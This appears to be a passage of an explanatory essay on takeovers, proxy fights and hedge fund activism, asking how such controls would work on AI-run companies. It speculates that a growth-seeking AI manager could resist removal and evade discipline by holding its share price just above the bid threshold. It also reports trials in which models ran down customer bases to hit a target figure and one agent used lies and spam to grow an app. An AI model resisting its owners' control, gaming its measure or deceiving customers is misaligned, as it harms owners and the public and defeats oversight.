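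Financing would also remain difficult. Warner's directors doubted that Paramount's money would arrive; they did not complain that its plans were badly written. A promise from Larry Ellison mattered because he was rich enough to keep it. An AI-run bidder would need a backer with comparable wealth, or a fortune of its own built from cash it had not paid out to its owners.

The target would also have an AI, which could answer a bid within hours, look for rival buyers, and draft a poison pill for the directors to adopt the same day. The bidder would then gain little advantage from speed, while the incumbent would still benefit from every delay the law allows. An AI managing the target would also have no share awards to cash in, so a bidder could not rely on a reward like Zaslav's to win its support. It would accept a good price without one if it served its owners, but if it sought growth, it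 would lose everything it valued by giving way and could resist for as long as the directors let it.

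## How proxy fights and activist hedge funds replace managers

An incumbent needs the directors' support to resist a bid, and shareholders can vote the directors out. A challenger that wants a new policy or chief executive can therefore buy a few percent of the shares and ask the other owners for their votes, instead of buying the whole company. The best-known challengers are activist hedge funds. A hedge fund is a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions, and its manager takes a share of the profits.

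### The steps of a campaign

The fund begins by buying shares quietly. Brav, Jiang and colleagues found in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008) that the median fund's stake peaked at 9.1%. Once its stake passes 5%, the fund must disclose its holding and its plans, as a bidder does. It usually takes its demands to the managers in private first. It may want the company to sell a division, pay out more cash, put itself up for sale or replace the chief executive. If the talks fail, the fund publishes its criticisms and nominates candidates for the board before the deadline in the company's bylaws.

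Until 2022, each side in an American proxy fight sent out its own card with its own candidates, and a shareholder who didn't attend the meeting had to choose one of the two cards. Each side must now use a universal proxy card, which lists everybody's candidates, and the challenger must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. If three seats are open, a shareholder who likes two of the company's candidates and one of the fund's can vote for those three. Saffari's *2026 Proxy Season Review* concludes that the new card has made a single seat easier to win and a majority nearly impossible. Barclays' *2024 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2025) judged that the card had not fundamentally changed how proxy fights work.

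Elliott Investment Management, the busiest activist fund, went through all these steps at the oil refiner Phillips 66. In February 2024 the company added a director with Elliott's support, according to Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Energy Sector* (2026). Elliott was not satisfied and nominated four candidates in 2025, and shareholders elected two of them. Phillips 66 had a staggered board, so the incumbents kept their majority. In March 2026 the company appointed two more directors after further talks with Elliott.

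Most campaigns never reach a vote. The company offers the fund one or more board seats, and the fund typically promises not to campaign again for a set period.

### Why the other owners decide

A fund with 9% of the shares cannot elect a director by itself. Suppose the holders of 80% of the shares vote, and one of the fund's candidates is running against one incumbent. The candidate needs the votes of just over 40% of all shares. The fund has 9%, so it needs another 31% from the other voters, who hold 71%. That is about 44% of their votes.

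Few of those votes now belong to the scattered individuals Means described. Gramitto Ricci and Sautter (2026) point out in *Corporate Disenfranchisement* that people who invest through institutions cede their votes to fund managers. Three index fund companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are the top shareholders of large and small American companies, and together held over a quarter of Phillips 66.

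In 2013 the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon explained in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* why such institutions need an activist. A fund manager who spends money to improve one company raises the returns of every competing fund that holds the same shares, so institutions rarely start campaigns. But they will consider a proposal and decide whether it is right if an activist has found the company, paid for the research and made the case. American law also encourages them to stay passive. An institution that presses a company too hard may lose the right to use a simpler disclosure form for passive investors, and Barclays' *Q1 2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2025) reported that new official guidance on this had led many to reconsider how they talk to companies.

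The free-rider problem that blocks tender offers doesn't arise in a vote. Shareholders who vote for the fund's candidates keep their shares and get their full portion of any improvement in value, so they gain nothing by holding out. Because they will still own the company, they also have a reason to care what the new directors do, unlike shareholders who sell to a bidder for cash. A growth-seeking challenger should therefore find it harder to win votes than to buy shares.

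This protection fails if the voters don't bear the consequences. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which Mylan Laboratories had agreed to buy. Perry bought a large block of Mylan shares and used swaps, contracts that pass gains and losses to somebody else, to shed most of the risk. It could then vote for Mylan to pay a high price for King and lose little if Mylan's shares fell. The merger collapsed. In 2009 Perry paid $150,000 to settle a regulator's complaint that it had failed to disclose its stake, but the regulator did not address the accusation of vote buying.

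Borrowing shares over the record date, which determines who may vote, has a similar effect. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, a 2007 paper by Susan Christoffersen and three colleagues, found that the average vote in the American share-lending market sold for nothing. Delaware courts let shareholders sell their votes unless the purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders. A growth-seeking fund could use these methods to win a contest that it would lose if only people with money at stake voted.

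### Who pays for a campaign

*The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (Nickolay Gantchev, 2013) estimates the cost of each stage of an activist campaign. A campaign that ended in a proxy fight cost $10.7 million on average, including $5.9 million for the fight itself. After costs, the average activist's return was close to zero, although the best quarter of funds earned higher returns on their campaigns than on their other investments.

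If a campaign raises the shares of a $1 billion company by 7%, a fund that bought 9.1% before the rise gains about $6.4 million, which is less than the cost of a full proxy fight. The other shareholders gain $63.6 million without spending anything. With the same stake and percentage rise, the company would have to be worth about $1.7 billion for the fund to break even. Many badly run smaller companies would therefore escape a proxy fight unless the fund could settle early or expected a much larger improvement. If AI systems made research cheaper, funds could profitably target more of these companies, though they would still have to persuade the other shareholders.

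Incumbent directors have a personal reason to settle. In *Shareholder Democracy in Play* (2014), Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura studied all American proxy contests from 1996 to 2010 and found that directors who had faced a contest later lost seats at other companies too. At companies with staggered boards, they compared directors who had to defend their seats with colleagues who did not, and those up for election fared worse. They estimated that the median director under direct threat lost between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in income until retirement. The human directors of an AI-run company still have careers to protect, even though its AI management does not, and a campaign might frighten them into examining plans they used to approve without reading.

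### What happens to the companies

The 7% rise in the example comes from a study by Brav and colleagues of hedge fund campaigns in the United States from 2001 to 2006. Targets' shares outperformed expectations by an average of between 7% and 8% from 20 trading days before the fund's disclosure to 20 days after it, and the gain did not reverse over the following year. The funds succeeded at least partly in two thirds of cases and were openly hostile in fewer than 30%.

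Investors who bid up a target's shares were mostly reacting to the prospect of a campaign, rather than copying a good stock picker. Brav and colleagues checked this with funds that had already disclosed large holdings in the target before announcing any activism. The price rise was only slightly smaller when these funds announced a campaign. The gain did not seem to come at the expense of lenders, since targets without long-term debt did slightly better than the rest. But in the year after the announcement, the average pay of targets' chief executives fell by about $1 million, and their rate of departure rose by almost ten percentage points compared with similar firms.

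Critics of activism replied that the funds raise share prices briefly by cutting spending that would have paid off later. In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) followed companies for five years after roughly 2,000 interventions between 1994 and 2007. They found no support for the critics' claim, even for the kinds of intervention that companies resist most.

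It is hard to know how these companies would have done if the funds had left them alone. Activists pick companies at a low point, and many such companies recover anyway. Suppose a target's valuation rises from 70% to 80% of its industry's average after a campaign, while similar companies without an activist rise from 70% to 85%. The target's gain is then not evidence that the campaign helped. Martijn Cremers and three colleagues made comparisons of this kind in *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value*, first circulated in 2015, and found that targets improved less than similar companies that had also been doing badly. The result depends on how well the comparison companies match the targets, because an activist may know of problems that the accounts don't show.

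Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure found a different weakness in their 2019 paper, *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*. Long-term share returns look good when every target counts equally, but only because of the smallest fifth of the companies, whose average market value was $22 million. When they weighted companies by value, the long-term return was indistinguishable from zero, and targets' operating performance improved no more than that of matched companies. They found no harm to shareholders either. Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that activists ruin companies for a quick profit, but they are much weaker evidence that activists improve the typical large company.

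### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Activism has grown since those studies, although counts vary with what each firm includes. Barclays, a bank that advises companies on activism, counts campaigns at companies worth more than $500 million. Its annual survey, *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), reported a record 255 campaigns in 2025. The investment bank Lazard's *Annual Review of Shareholder Activism 2025* (2026) reported 297. Legal 500 reports that Barclays counted 179 in the first nine months of 2026, 7% fewer than in the same period of 2025.

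Very few of these campaigns end in a contested vote, and activists often lose when they do. In 2024 they won seats in three of ten American proxy fights and got six of the 38 seats they sought, according to Barclays. *Shareholder Activism* (2025), citing the bank's figures, reports that they won seats in four of eight in the first half of 2025. Of the 98 campaigns in Saffari's review that concluded in 2026, six went to a vote. Activists gained 58 board seats, 57 of them by settlement. Chip Wilson, the founder of the clothing company Lululemon, got two seats in May by dropping his proxy fight, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Wildest Campaigns of 2026* (2026). Activists won 87 seats worldwide in the first nine months of the year, according to Barclays.

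One or two new directors can't dismiss a chief executive without support from the rest of the board, yet many chief executives leave after a campaign. *Activist investors set record number of campaigns in 2025, Barclays data shows* (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026) reports that the number who resigned within a year of a campaign rose from 24 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and a record 32 in 2025. Another 23 had left by the end of September 2026. Saffari counts 49 departures, evidently using a wider definition. Some of these chief executives would have left anyway, so the increase of almost ten percentage points in turnover in Brav and colleagues' older data is a better guide to activism's effect. Shareholders occasionally vote out a chief executive themselves. Early in 2025, shareholders of Air Products, which had failed to buy Airgas, declined to re-elect its chief executive to the board after a campaign by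 the fund Mantle Ridge.

### Asking for cash, or for a sale

When one company buys another, the target's spare cash stays inside the combined firm, where the acquirer's managers can spend it, though lenders may limit that spending if the managers borrowed to make the purchase. A fund with 9% of the target's shares can't spend the cash itself. To receive $9 million, it has to get the company to pay out $100 million, of which the other shareholders receive $91 million.

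The targets in Brav and colleagues' study had paid out less than comparable companies. After the campaigns, their yearly payout rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of market value, from a general average of 2.2%. For a company worth $1 billion, that is an extra $3 million to $5 million a year. Campaigns over payouts and other uses of capital have lately become more common. Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) found that they made up 39% of all campaigns in the first half of 2026, against 23% historically, mainly because of a surge in Japan.

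Yet investors responded much more to demands for a sale. In Brav and colleagues' data, a campaign to sell the company added 8.5% to the share price, while the effect of demands about payout and debt was indistinguishable from zero. In *Investor Activism and Takeovers* (2009), Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor studied campaigns from 1993 to 2006 and found that the high returns to activism came from targets that were eventually acquired. Returns for companies that stayed independent were indistinguishable from zero.

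A record 22% of activists' demands in the first nine months of 2026 were for the target to sell itself. Rossman, who leads Barclays' team, explained activists' reasoning to Reuters in *Activist investors make bigger push for campaigns in H1, seek more M&A* (2026): "why waste time trying to fix companies when the easier argument is to sell". A sale gives the target's shareholders a premium, but the buyer may itself be an AI-run firm seeking growth.

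### When an AI runs the fund

Activists increasingly use AI to identify targets, according to a Diligent survey described in Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season*. If a fund's AI also chose the demands, negotiated the settlements and decided what to do with the proceeds, the fund would be an AI-run firm, and it might seek growth like any other.

Even so, a fund that seeks to grow its assets could benefit the owners of its targets. Payouts from companies in its portfolio add to those assets, so it would press the companies to pay out cash, and the other shareholders would receive their part. It would not need to find a better manager. If an AI-run company reinvested too much, the new directors could try to change the system's instructions without replacing it. That would work only if the system followed the new instructions and the directors could tell whether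 it did.

The fund's own investors would be in a weaker position, because the cash goes to the fund first. Brav and colleagues describe them as passive partners with little or no say in the business, who typically pay 2% of the fund's assets each year plus 20% of its return. Ignoring smaller details of how funds calculate fees, this arrangement can reward size more than performance:

| | Small fund | Large fund |
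|---|---|---|
| Assets | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Return before fees | 15%, or $150 million | 5%, or $250 million |
| Fee on assets | $20 million | $100 million |
| Fee on return | $30 million | $50 million |
| Left for investors | $100 million, or 10% | $100 million, or 2% |

The large fund earns three times the fees of the small one, although its investors receive a fifth of the return on their money. A growth-seeking system could have the management company spend the fees on computing power, staff or its own holdings. Investors who withdrew later would not get those fees back.

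Hedge fund investors' main protection is the right to withdraw their money. Withdrawal takes resources away from the manager, whereas an unhappy shareholder in a company can only sell the shares to someone else, which leaves the company's resources untouched. Fama and Jensen compared withdrawal to a partial takeover that each investor can carry out without a proxy fight or a tender offer. It requires no rival manager and no agreement among the investors, so it would still work if every possible replacement were an AI with the same failings.

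Hedge funds limit investors' right to withdraw their money. Brav and colleagues estimate from portfolio turnover that activists hold their investments for about 20 months. A fund that had to return money after a bad quarter might have to sell its stake in the middle of a campaign, and a target that knew this could just wait. Funds may therefore lock investors in for two years or longer. Investors in Pershing Square Holdings, the listed fund that Bill Ackman's firm manages, can sell their shares on the stock market but can't ask the fund for their money back. A growth-seeking AI would have good reason to prefer that structure, and could offer lower fees to persuade investors to accept it.

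Investors also have to know when to leave. The prices of listed shares are public, and outside accountants can check that a fund really owns what it reports, so an AI could not easily invent its returns. But returns reveal a manager's quality very slowly. Suppose a fund's campaigns cost its investors 3 percentage points a year on average compared with the market, while luck typically moves each year's result by 15 points in either direction. After n years, the uncertainty in the average is

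15/√n points.

A loss of 3 points would be twice that uncertainty, a common standard of statistical evidence, only after 100 years of data. Investors would learn faster from a record of what the fund demanded in each campaign and how the target did afterwards, provided that somebody other than the fund's own AI compiled it.

Many of a hedge fund's investors are institutions that invest for other people. If a pension fund let an AI system choose its fund managers, that system would decide when to withdraw money from the hedge fund, and it might accept the same explanations for poor returns that had convinced the hedge fund's AI.

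## Whether the threat of removal changes what managers do

Takeovers and activist campaigns can help owners through two channels. In the selection channel, a better manager replaces a worse one, which can work regardless of how either manager feels about it. In the incentive channel, managers serve owners better because they fear losing their jobs, and this can happen without anyone bidding for their companies. Both channels apply to human managers, but an AI manager may have nothing to fear, so it matters which channel has produced the benefits so far.

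### The size of the threat

On average, the threat costs a manager

probability of removal × loss on removal.

*Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2014) estimates how often hostile bidders took over listed American companies, excluding banks, utilities, railroads and airlines. The yearly chance peaked at 0.52% in 1973 and was 0.23% in 1987. From 1995 to 2013 it ranged from almost zero to 0.10%. Suppose a chief executive would lose $20 million in future pay if removed. Even if every hostile takeover ended in dismissal, the expected loss would have been $104,000 a year in 1973 and at most $20,000 a year in the later period.

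Friendly takeovers add to the threat of removal. Martin and McConnell (1991), in *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover*, followed the top managers of 253 American companies after successful tender offers between 1958 and 1984. Of these companies, 41.9% changed their top manager between the announcement and the first anniversary of the takeover, a period of about 14 months on average, compared with a yearly average of 9.9% before the offers. Turnover did not differ between hostile and friendly takeovers.

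But a risk that falls equally on good and bad managers gives nobody a reason to improve. The incentive is only

(probability of removal if wasteful − probability of removal if not) × loss on removal.

In the data of Edmans and colleagues, companies with a large discount were only one percentage point more likely to receive a bid in a given year than companies with a small one. If a takeover adds about 30 points to a chief executive's chance of leaving, the large discount raises that chance by 0.3 points a year. For the chief executive with $20 million to lose, that is an expected loss of $60,000 a year, which is small compared with the extra pay for running a larger firm. The true figure may be higher, partly because directors sometimes dismiss a chief executive before a bidder appears.

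### Whether bidders go after bad managers

In *Hostile takeovers and the correction of managerial failure*, Franks and Mayer (1996) studied 33 successful hostile takeovers announced in the United Kingdom in 1985 and 1986. Many of the targets' directors left afterwards. Yet in the five years before the bids, the targets' shares had done about as well as those of similarly sized companies in the same industry that did not merge. Franks and Mayer concluded that hostile takeovers do not discipline managers.

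American studies disagree about whether takeover targets had been performing poorly. *The Disciplinary Motive for Takeovers* (Agrawal and Jaffe, 2002) reviewed several decades of them. In one, the targets of 95 tender offers had fallen 56% short of expectations over the ten years before the offer. In another, the targets of 85 mergers had beaten expectations by 13% over a two-to-three-year period well before the announcement. Many of the other results were indistinguishable from zero. Agrawal and Jaffe's own large study, *Do Takeover Targets Underperform?* (2003), found little sign of poor performance in either share returns or operating results.

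Share returns are an imprecise test, though, because they fall when managers get worse, but not when managers have always been bad. If a company could be worth 140 but has been stuck at 100 for ten years, its shareholders still earn a normal return, since the price already reflected the waste when the ten years began. Operating results are a better test, but a company with average profits may still be capable of much higher ones.

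Bidders may look for troubled industries more than for bad managers. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) found in *Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control* that, among the largest American industrial companies, boards tended to dismiss managers whose companies lagged behind their industry, while hostile bidders concentrated on industries that were doing badly as a whole. This would explain why hostile targets often had low valuations, as Lehn reported, but looked ordinary beside their competitors. Browne and Rosengren, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found these targets to be neither "dogs" nor "stars".

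Managers may be at fault for how their company responds to conditions in its industry, even if they didn't cause those conditions. If demand for oil falls and every oil company keeps drilling, a board that compares its chief executive with competitors will see no problem. An outside bidder can still profit by buying one of the companies and stopping the drilling. Takeovers may therefore be most useful against failings that a whole industry shares, as long as the bidder does not share them.

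The best evidence for selection comes from what happens after the purchase. Martin and McConnell divided their targets into 141 that changed their top manager within about two years and 112 that did not. Before the takeover, the companies that changed managers had performed poorly for their industry, while the others had performed about as well as their competitors. So new owners seem to distinguish between managers once they have control. But the companies that changed managers had not done significantly worse than the stock market, and a later study of 189 large companies, included in Agrawal and Jaffe's review, found no significant difference between targets that kept their chief executives and targets that lost them.

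### When laws changed the threat

Economists who want to know whether fear alone affects managers need the threat to change at companies that nobody is bidding for. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that obstructed hostile bids. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, could therefore compare a New York factory owned by a company incorporated in Delaware with one owned by a company incorporated in California. Delaware's 1988 law made only the Delaware company's managers safer from removal, while both factories faced the same local economy.

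After American states passed laws that made takeovers harder, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar staff. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. The size of the firms and their capital spending did not change significantly, which does not fit well with the theory that managers want to build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that many managers would rather avoid the unpleasant work of closing plants, starting new ones and arguing with staff. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that operating performance fell only where companies faced little competition.

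Legal scholars doubted that these laws had made managers much safer, because almost any board could block a bid without the legislature's help once Delaware's courts had approved the poison pill in the mid-1980s. Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2017) found that the type of law Bertrand and Mullainathan had used had no discernible effect on hostile takeovers, although a 2014 draft of the paper had reported a decline. Laws requiring a "fair price" for the remaining shareholders did reduce hostile bids, and companies with more legal protection from takeovers had lower values.

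The standard method also has a statistical problem. Because the states acted in different years, it partly compares companies under a new law with companies whose own state passed one earlier and which may still be adjusting. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, used newer methods that avoid such comparisons and found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect. But if the laws hardly changed the risk of a takeover, they can't show how managers respond to that risk. Baker's result therefore removes much of the evidence for the incentive channel without proving that the channel is weak.

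Two other comparisons give more support to the idea that the threat of removal changes what managers do. Mikkelson and Partch (1997), in *The decline of takeovers and disciplinary managerial turnover*, looked at American companies that stayed independent. Among the worst-performing quarter, 33% replaced their president, chief executive and board chair from 1984 to 1988, when takeovers were common, but only 17% did so from 1989 to 1993, when there were fewer. Ugur Lel and Darius Miller (2015), in *Does Takeover Activity Cause Managerial Discipline?*, compared countries that introduced takeover laws at different times. After the laws came in, poorly performing companies became more likely to be takeover targets and to replace their chief executives. Other things changed in these periods and countries too, but both results suggest that takeovers make directors stricter, which raises a chief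 executive's chance of removal even if no bidder appears.

### Why the threat may deter too little or do harm

In criminal law, general deterrence means that punishing one offender discourages others. The law professor John Coffee doubted in a 1984 article, *Regulating the Market for Corporate Control*, that takeovers do this for managers in general. Bidders have to pay a large premium, so they can only profit from serious mismanagement. For the company that could be worth 140, with a bid cost of 5, a premium of 40% means that a bid pays only if the market price is below

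135 ÷ 1.4 = 96.4.

The manager can waste up to 43, almost a third of what the company could be worth, without attracting a bid. Coffee also thought bidders would avoid the worst companies as too risky and would struggle to finance buying the largest.

Coffee's point about size soon looked weaker. In 1988 the buyout firm KKR agreed to pay about $25 billion, mostly borrowed, for the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco. Activist funds can also profit from smaller failings, since they don't have to pay a premium for the whole company. His argument about the premium still holds for hostile bids, and it helps explain why the incentive in the American data is so small.

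The economist Jeremy Stein raised the opposite worry in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988), that the threat may work but make managers too concerned with this year's profits. Suppose a company is worth 120, and a research project would raise its value to 130 but reduce its profits for two years. Investors can't tell low profits caused by research from low profits caused by a failing business, so the share price falls to 100. A better-informed bidder offers 115 and the shareholders accept. Without the project they would have had shares worth 120, so even a manager who serves them faithfully may cancel it.

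If fear of takeovers held back investment on a large scale, companies should have invested more once the state laws protected them. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that capital spending did not change and that companies opened fewer new plants. But Stein's problem should be worst for research, which is harder for investors to see than plants. Cremers and colleagues found that laws confirming a company's right to adopt a poison pill raised company values, particularly at more innovative firms. Baker's criticism of studies of state laws is a reason to be cautious about both results.

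Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), questioned whether the gains from takeovers come from better management. Young employees may accept low pay because the company has led them to expect good pay later. This promise isn't in a contract, so they rely on managers to keep it. If the company owes its older staff $30 million in this way, a bidder can pay shareholders a premium of $25 million, dismiss the managers, refuse to pay the staff, and still make $5 million before costs, even though the company produces no more than before. Employees and suppliers elsewhere then become less willing to learn skills or buy equipment useful to only one company. In Shleifer and Summers's example of the airline TWA, the pay that unions gave up after Carl Icahn's takeover was enough to account for the whole premium.

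Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier paper, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, found that yearly wages rose by 1% to 2%, or about $500, after states restricted takeovers, which fits the idea that the threat of takeover holds down pay. But their later study found that productivity fell under the same laws, whereas Shleifer and Summers would expect more trust to raise it. In 1990, Joshua Rosett examined thousands of American union contracts and found that union members' losses could explain only a small part of takeover premiums. *Do Hostile Mergers Destroy Jobs?*, by Conyon, Girma and colleagues, did not find that hostile takeovers in the United Kingdom affected the demand for labour differently from friendly ones. TWA seems to have been an extreme case, but it shows that a rise in the target's share price does not prove that the new manager is better.

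### When a chief executive can ask an AI instead of the board

Takeovers are a last resort for problems that directors have failed to notice or correct. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) presents a model in which AI makes the directors' job harder. Human chief executives look for deals and try to assess each one. Those who can't assess a deal can ask the board for help, but asking reveals that they may not be very able, and a strict board will replace them.

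With the values that Ferreira and Li use in their illustrations, scaled up to a deal worth $100 million, the chief executive earns a bonus of $4 million if the deal succeeds and values keeping the job at $4.8 million. The board's help leads to success 60% of the time, so asking for it is worth $2.4 million. A strict board would cost the chief executive $4.8 million. He or she will therefore ask only if the chance that the board turns out to be strict is no more than

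2.4 ÷ 4.8 = 50%.

Shareholders respond by choosing a board with exactly that chance of being strict. They accept that some weak managers will stay, because a stricter board would get no information.

Now the chief executive gets an AI that can solve a fifth of the problems he or she can't. The board's help still works 60% of the time, but the private alternative works 20% of the time and reveals nothing. Because the job becomes safer in the new equilibrium, a smaller bonus of $3.3 million is enough to keep the chief executive looking for deals. The advantage of asking the board is now only 40% of $3.3 million, or about $1.3 million, and the board can be strict no more than 28% of the time. The model's formulas give these results:

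| | Chief executive needs help | Board is strict | Board replaces chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| AI solves some problems alone | 50% | 28% | 14% |
| AI also improves the chief executive's own work | 33% | 23% | 8% |

Some of the fall in the last row is harmless, since a chief executive who does better work raises the firm's value and needs replacing less often. But an AI that only substitutes for the board's advice lowers the firm's value, because weak managers stay longer. Giving directors AI too restores the board's strictness only if it improves their advice much more than it helps the chief executive. Ferreira, writing for the corporate governance research network ECGI, considers this unlikely because most independent directors work part-time and chief executives use AI daily. If the AI gave better advice than the board, the chief executive would have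 no reason to consult the directors.

The model contains no takeovers, but it implies that more bad managers would get past their boards, leaving more for outsiders to correct. In a model by Raff and Burkart, boards and takeovers can substitute for each other, so companies put less effort into supervising managers when takeover pressure is strong. Mikkelson and Partch's results suggest instead that boards become stricter when bidders are active. If so, owners could lose much of both protections at once, because AI would weaken the board from inside while hostile bids remain rare.

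### When the manager is an AI

An AI manager has no salary or career to lose. Unless its design gives it something equivalent to lose, the threat of removal gives it no incentive to act differently, however likely removal is. An AI that simply served its owners would not need the threat.

A growth-seeking AI would lose control of the company's resources if it were removed, and it might respond to that threat more precisely than a person would. If it calculated that a bid would be profitable only at a market price below 96.4, it could keep the price at 97 and reinvest as much as that allowed. The owners would gain something from the threat, but most of the waste would continue.

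Developers might be able to make an AI manager responsive to takeover threats, for example by training it in simulated companies where it earns rewards only for as long as the owners keep it. But that training could also teach it to value staying in charge for its own sake. In Ferreira and Li's model, chief executives hide their difficulties only because they value their jobs. If they placed no value on their jobs, the board would hear about every problem, however strict it was. Owners would probably do better with an AI that did not mind being replaced, even though the threat of a takeover would not influence it.

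The evidence on human managers is also a poor guide to what an AI would do without the threat of removal. The managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied apparently wanted less conflict and effort. An AI has no obvious reason to keep an old factory open just to avoid the unpleasantness of closing it, and it could start new projects without getting tired. Protecting AI managers from takeovers might therefore lead to the rapid growth that Bertrand and Mullainathan did not find among human managers.

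Takeovers would have to improve management mainly by replacing managers, and hostile bids alone would do this far too slowly. If they removed 0.1% of growth-seeking managers each year and every replacement served the owners, it would take about 690 years to replace half of them. At 5% a year, which would require many friendly takeovers as well, it would take about 14 years. Replacement could be faster with AI managers because many companies may use the same model. When one human chief executive wastes money, shareholders elsewhere learn little about their own. If a bidder showed that an AI model had wasted 40 at one company, a hundred other boards using that model would have reason to check for waste at their own companies, and could switch models without a takeover.

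The long-run share of growth-seeking managers depends heavily on which kind of manager replaces those removed. Suppose takeovers remove 5% of growth-seeking managers and 4% of owner-serving ones each year, a one-percentage-point gap like the one in Edmans and colleagues' data. If half of the replacements seek growth, 44% of companies will eventually have a growth-seeking manager. If 70% do, the figure is 65%, even though bidders still remove growth-seekers at a higher rate.

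Boards that switch models without a takeover would also select for whatever they can observe. If they judged an AI by the company's share price and the quality of the AI's explanations, developers would improve those, and a model that paid out cash might lose business to one that kept the cash and explained its decision better.

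## What AI systems have done when put in charge of a business

So far, a board considering an AI manager can judge it only by small trials. Since 2025, AI systems have run a few shops, a café, some tiny online businesses and many simulated companies. None of these trials involved a listed company or a takeover bid, but they give a first idea of how an AI manager handles other people's money.

### How much managing AI does in 2026

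OpenExecutive, an open-source system, is an example of the lowest degree of AI management. It presents one AI executive backed by eight specialist agents, including a strategy officer and a general counsel, and it can remember earlier decisions. But it only advises, according to TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic*. It can't sign documents for a company, and a person must decide whether to act on its recommendations.

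The startup Andon Labs goes further with a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. AI agents choose the stock and hire employees, and Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers". But this is still the middle degree, in which AI decides under human review. At the shop, a monitoring system compares the AI's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs staff, who can step in. When the AI first recommended dismissing an employee, Andon Labs staff reviewed the decision and carried it out themselves, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

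### When the goal is profit

The longest-running live trial is a small shop in the offices of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model named Claudius lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Anthropic then switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although a human still had to approve purchases. Anthropic decided to open shops in New York and London because its employees there wanted them, so the expansion is not evidence that Claudius sought growth.

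Andon Market has done worse. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years at $7,500 a month, gave the store's AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and told it to build a profitable business. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reports that the store had lost $62,000 after four months. Rent for four months comes to $30,000, so rent alone doesn't explain the loss.

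Luna ordered too much stock and was extremely lenient with its staff, but it did not waste the money on expansion. It approved every request for time off, even when this forced the shop to close, and forgave all 27 late arrivals. One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, which it did only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its own attendance policy. This behavior is closer to the "quiet life" that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human managers than to growth-seeking. An AI trained by its developer to be agreeable may also avoid unpleasant decisions. Anthropic suspected that such training caused many of Claudius's mistakes.

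Poor memory explains some of the waste. The Stockholm café opened in April 2026 under an agent based on Google's Gemini, with a budget of $21,000 and instructions to be profitable and friendly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the spending was on set-up, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs thought it had forgotten its earlier orders once they dropped out of the text it could take in at one time.

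Simulations allow longer trials with no help from people. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The highest average score in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) is $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, more than five times as much.

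*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and told it to have as much cash as possible after 500 days. Thirteen ended with less than they started with, even in the best of their three attempts. Claude Fable 5 did best with $12.6 million, but a simple rule that kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers reached $15.8 million. The researchers had tried many versions of the rule and reported the best one, so the comparison favors the rule. In *CEO Arena* (2026), where eight models ran competing companies, a rule-based manager came fourth and never went bankrupt.

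In their best runs on *CEO-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol built up large customer bases, then let them fall to zero well before the run ended on day 500. Both still finished with more than $1 million. A manager that valued size for its own sake would be unlikely to do that, and doing it at a company that continued past day 500 would badly harm the owners. The models seem to have pursued the number that the researchers had told them to maximise, regardless of what happened to the rest of the business.

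### When the goal is growth

In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the research group Bottleneck Labs describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours, the app had grown from 61 users to 66 but had no new revenue, and $250.50 remained. The agent had spent much of the day looking for ways to reach customers and had resorted to lies and spam.

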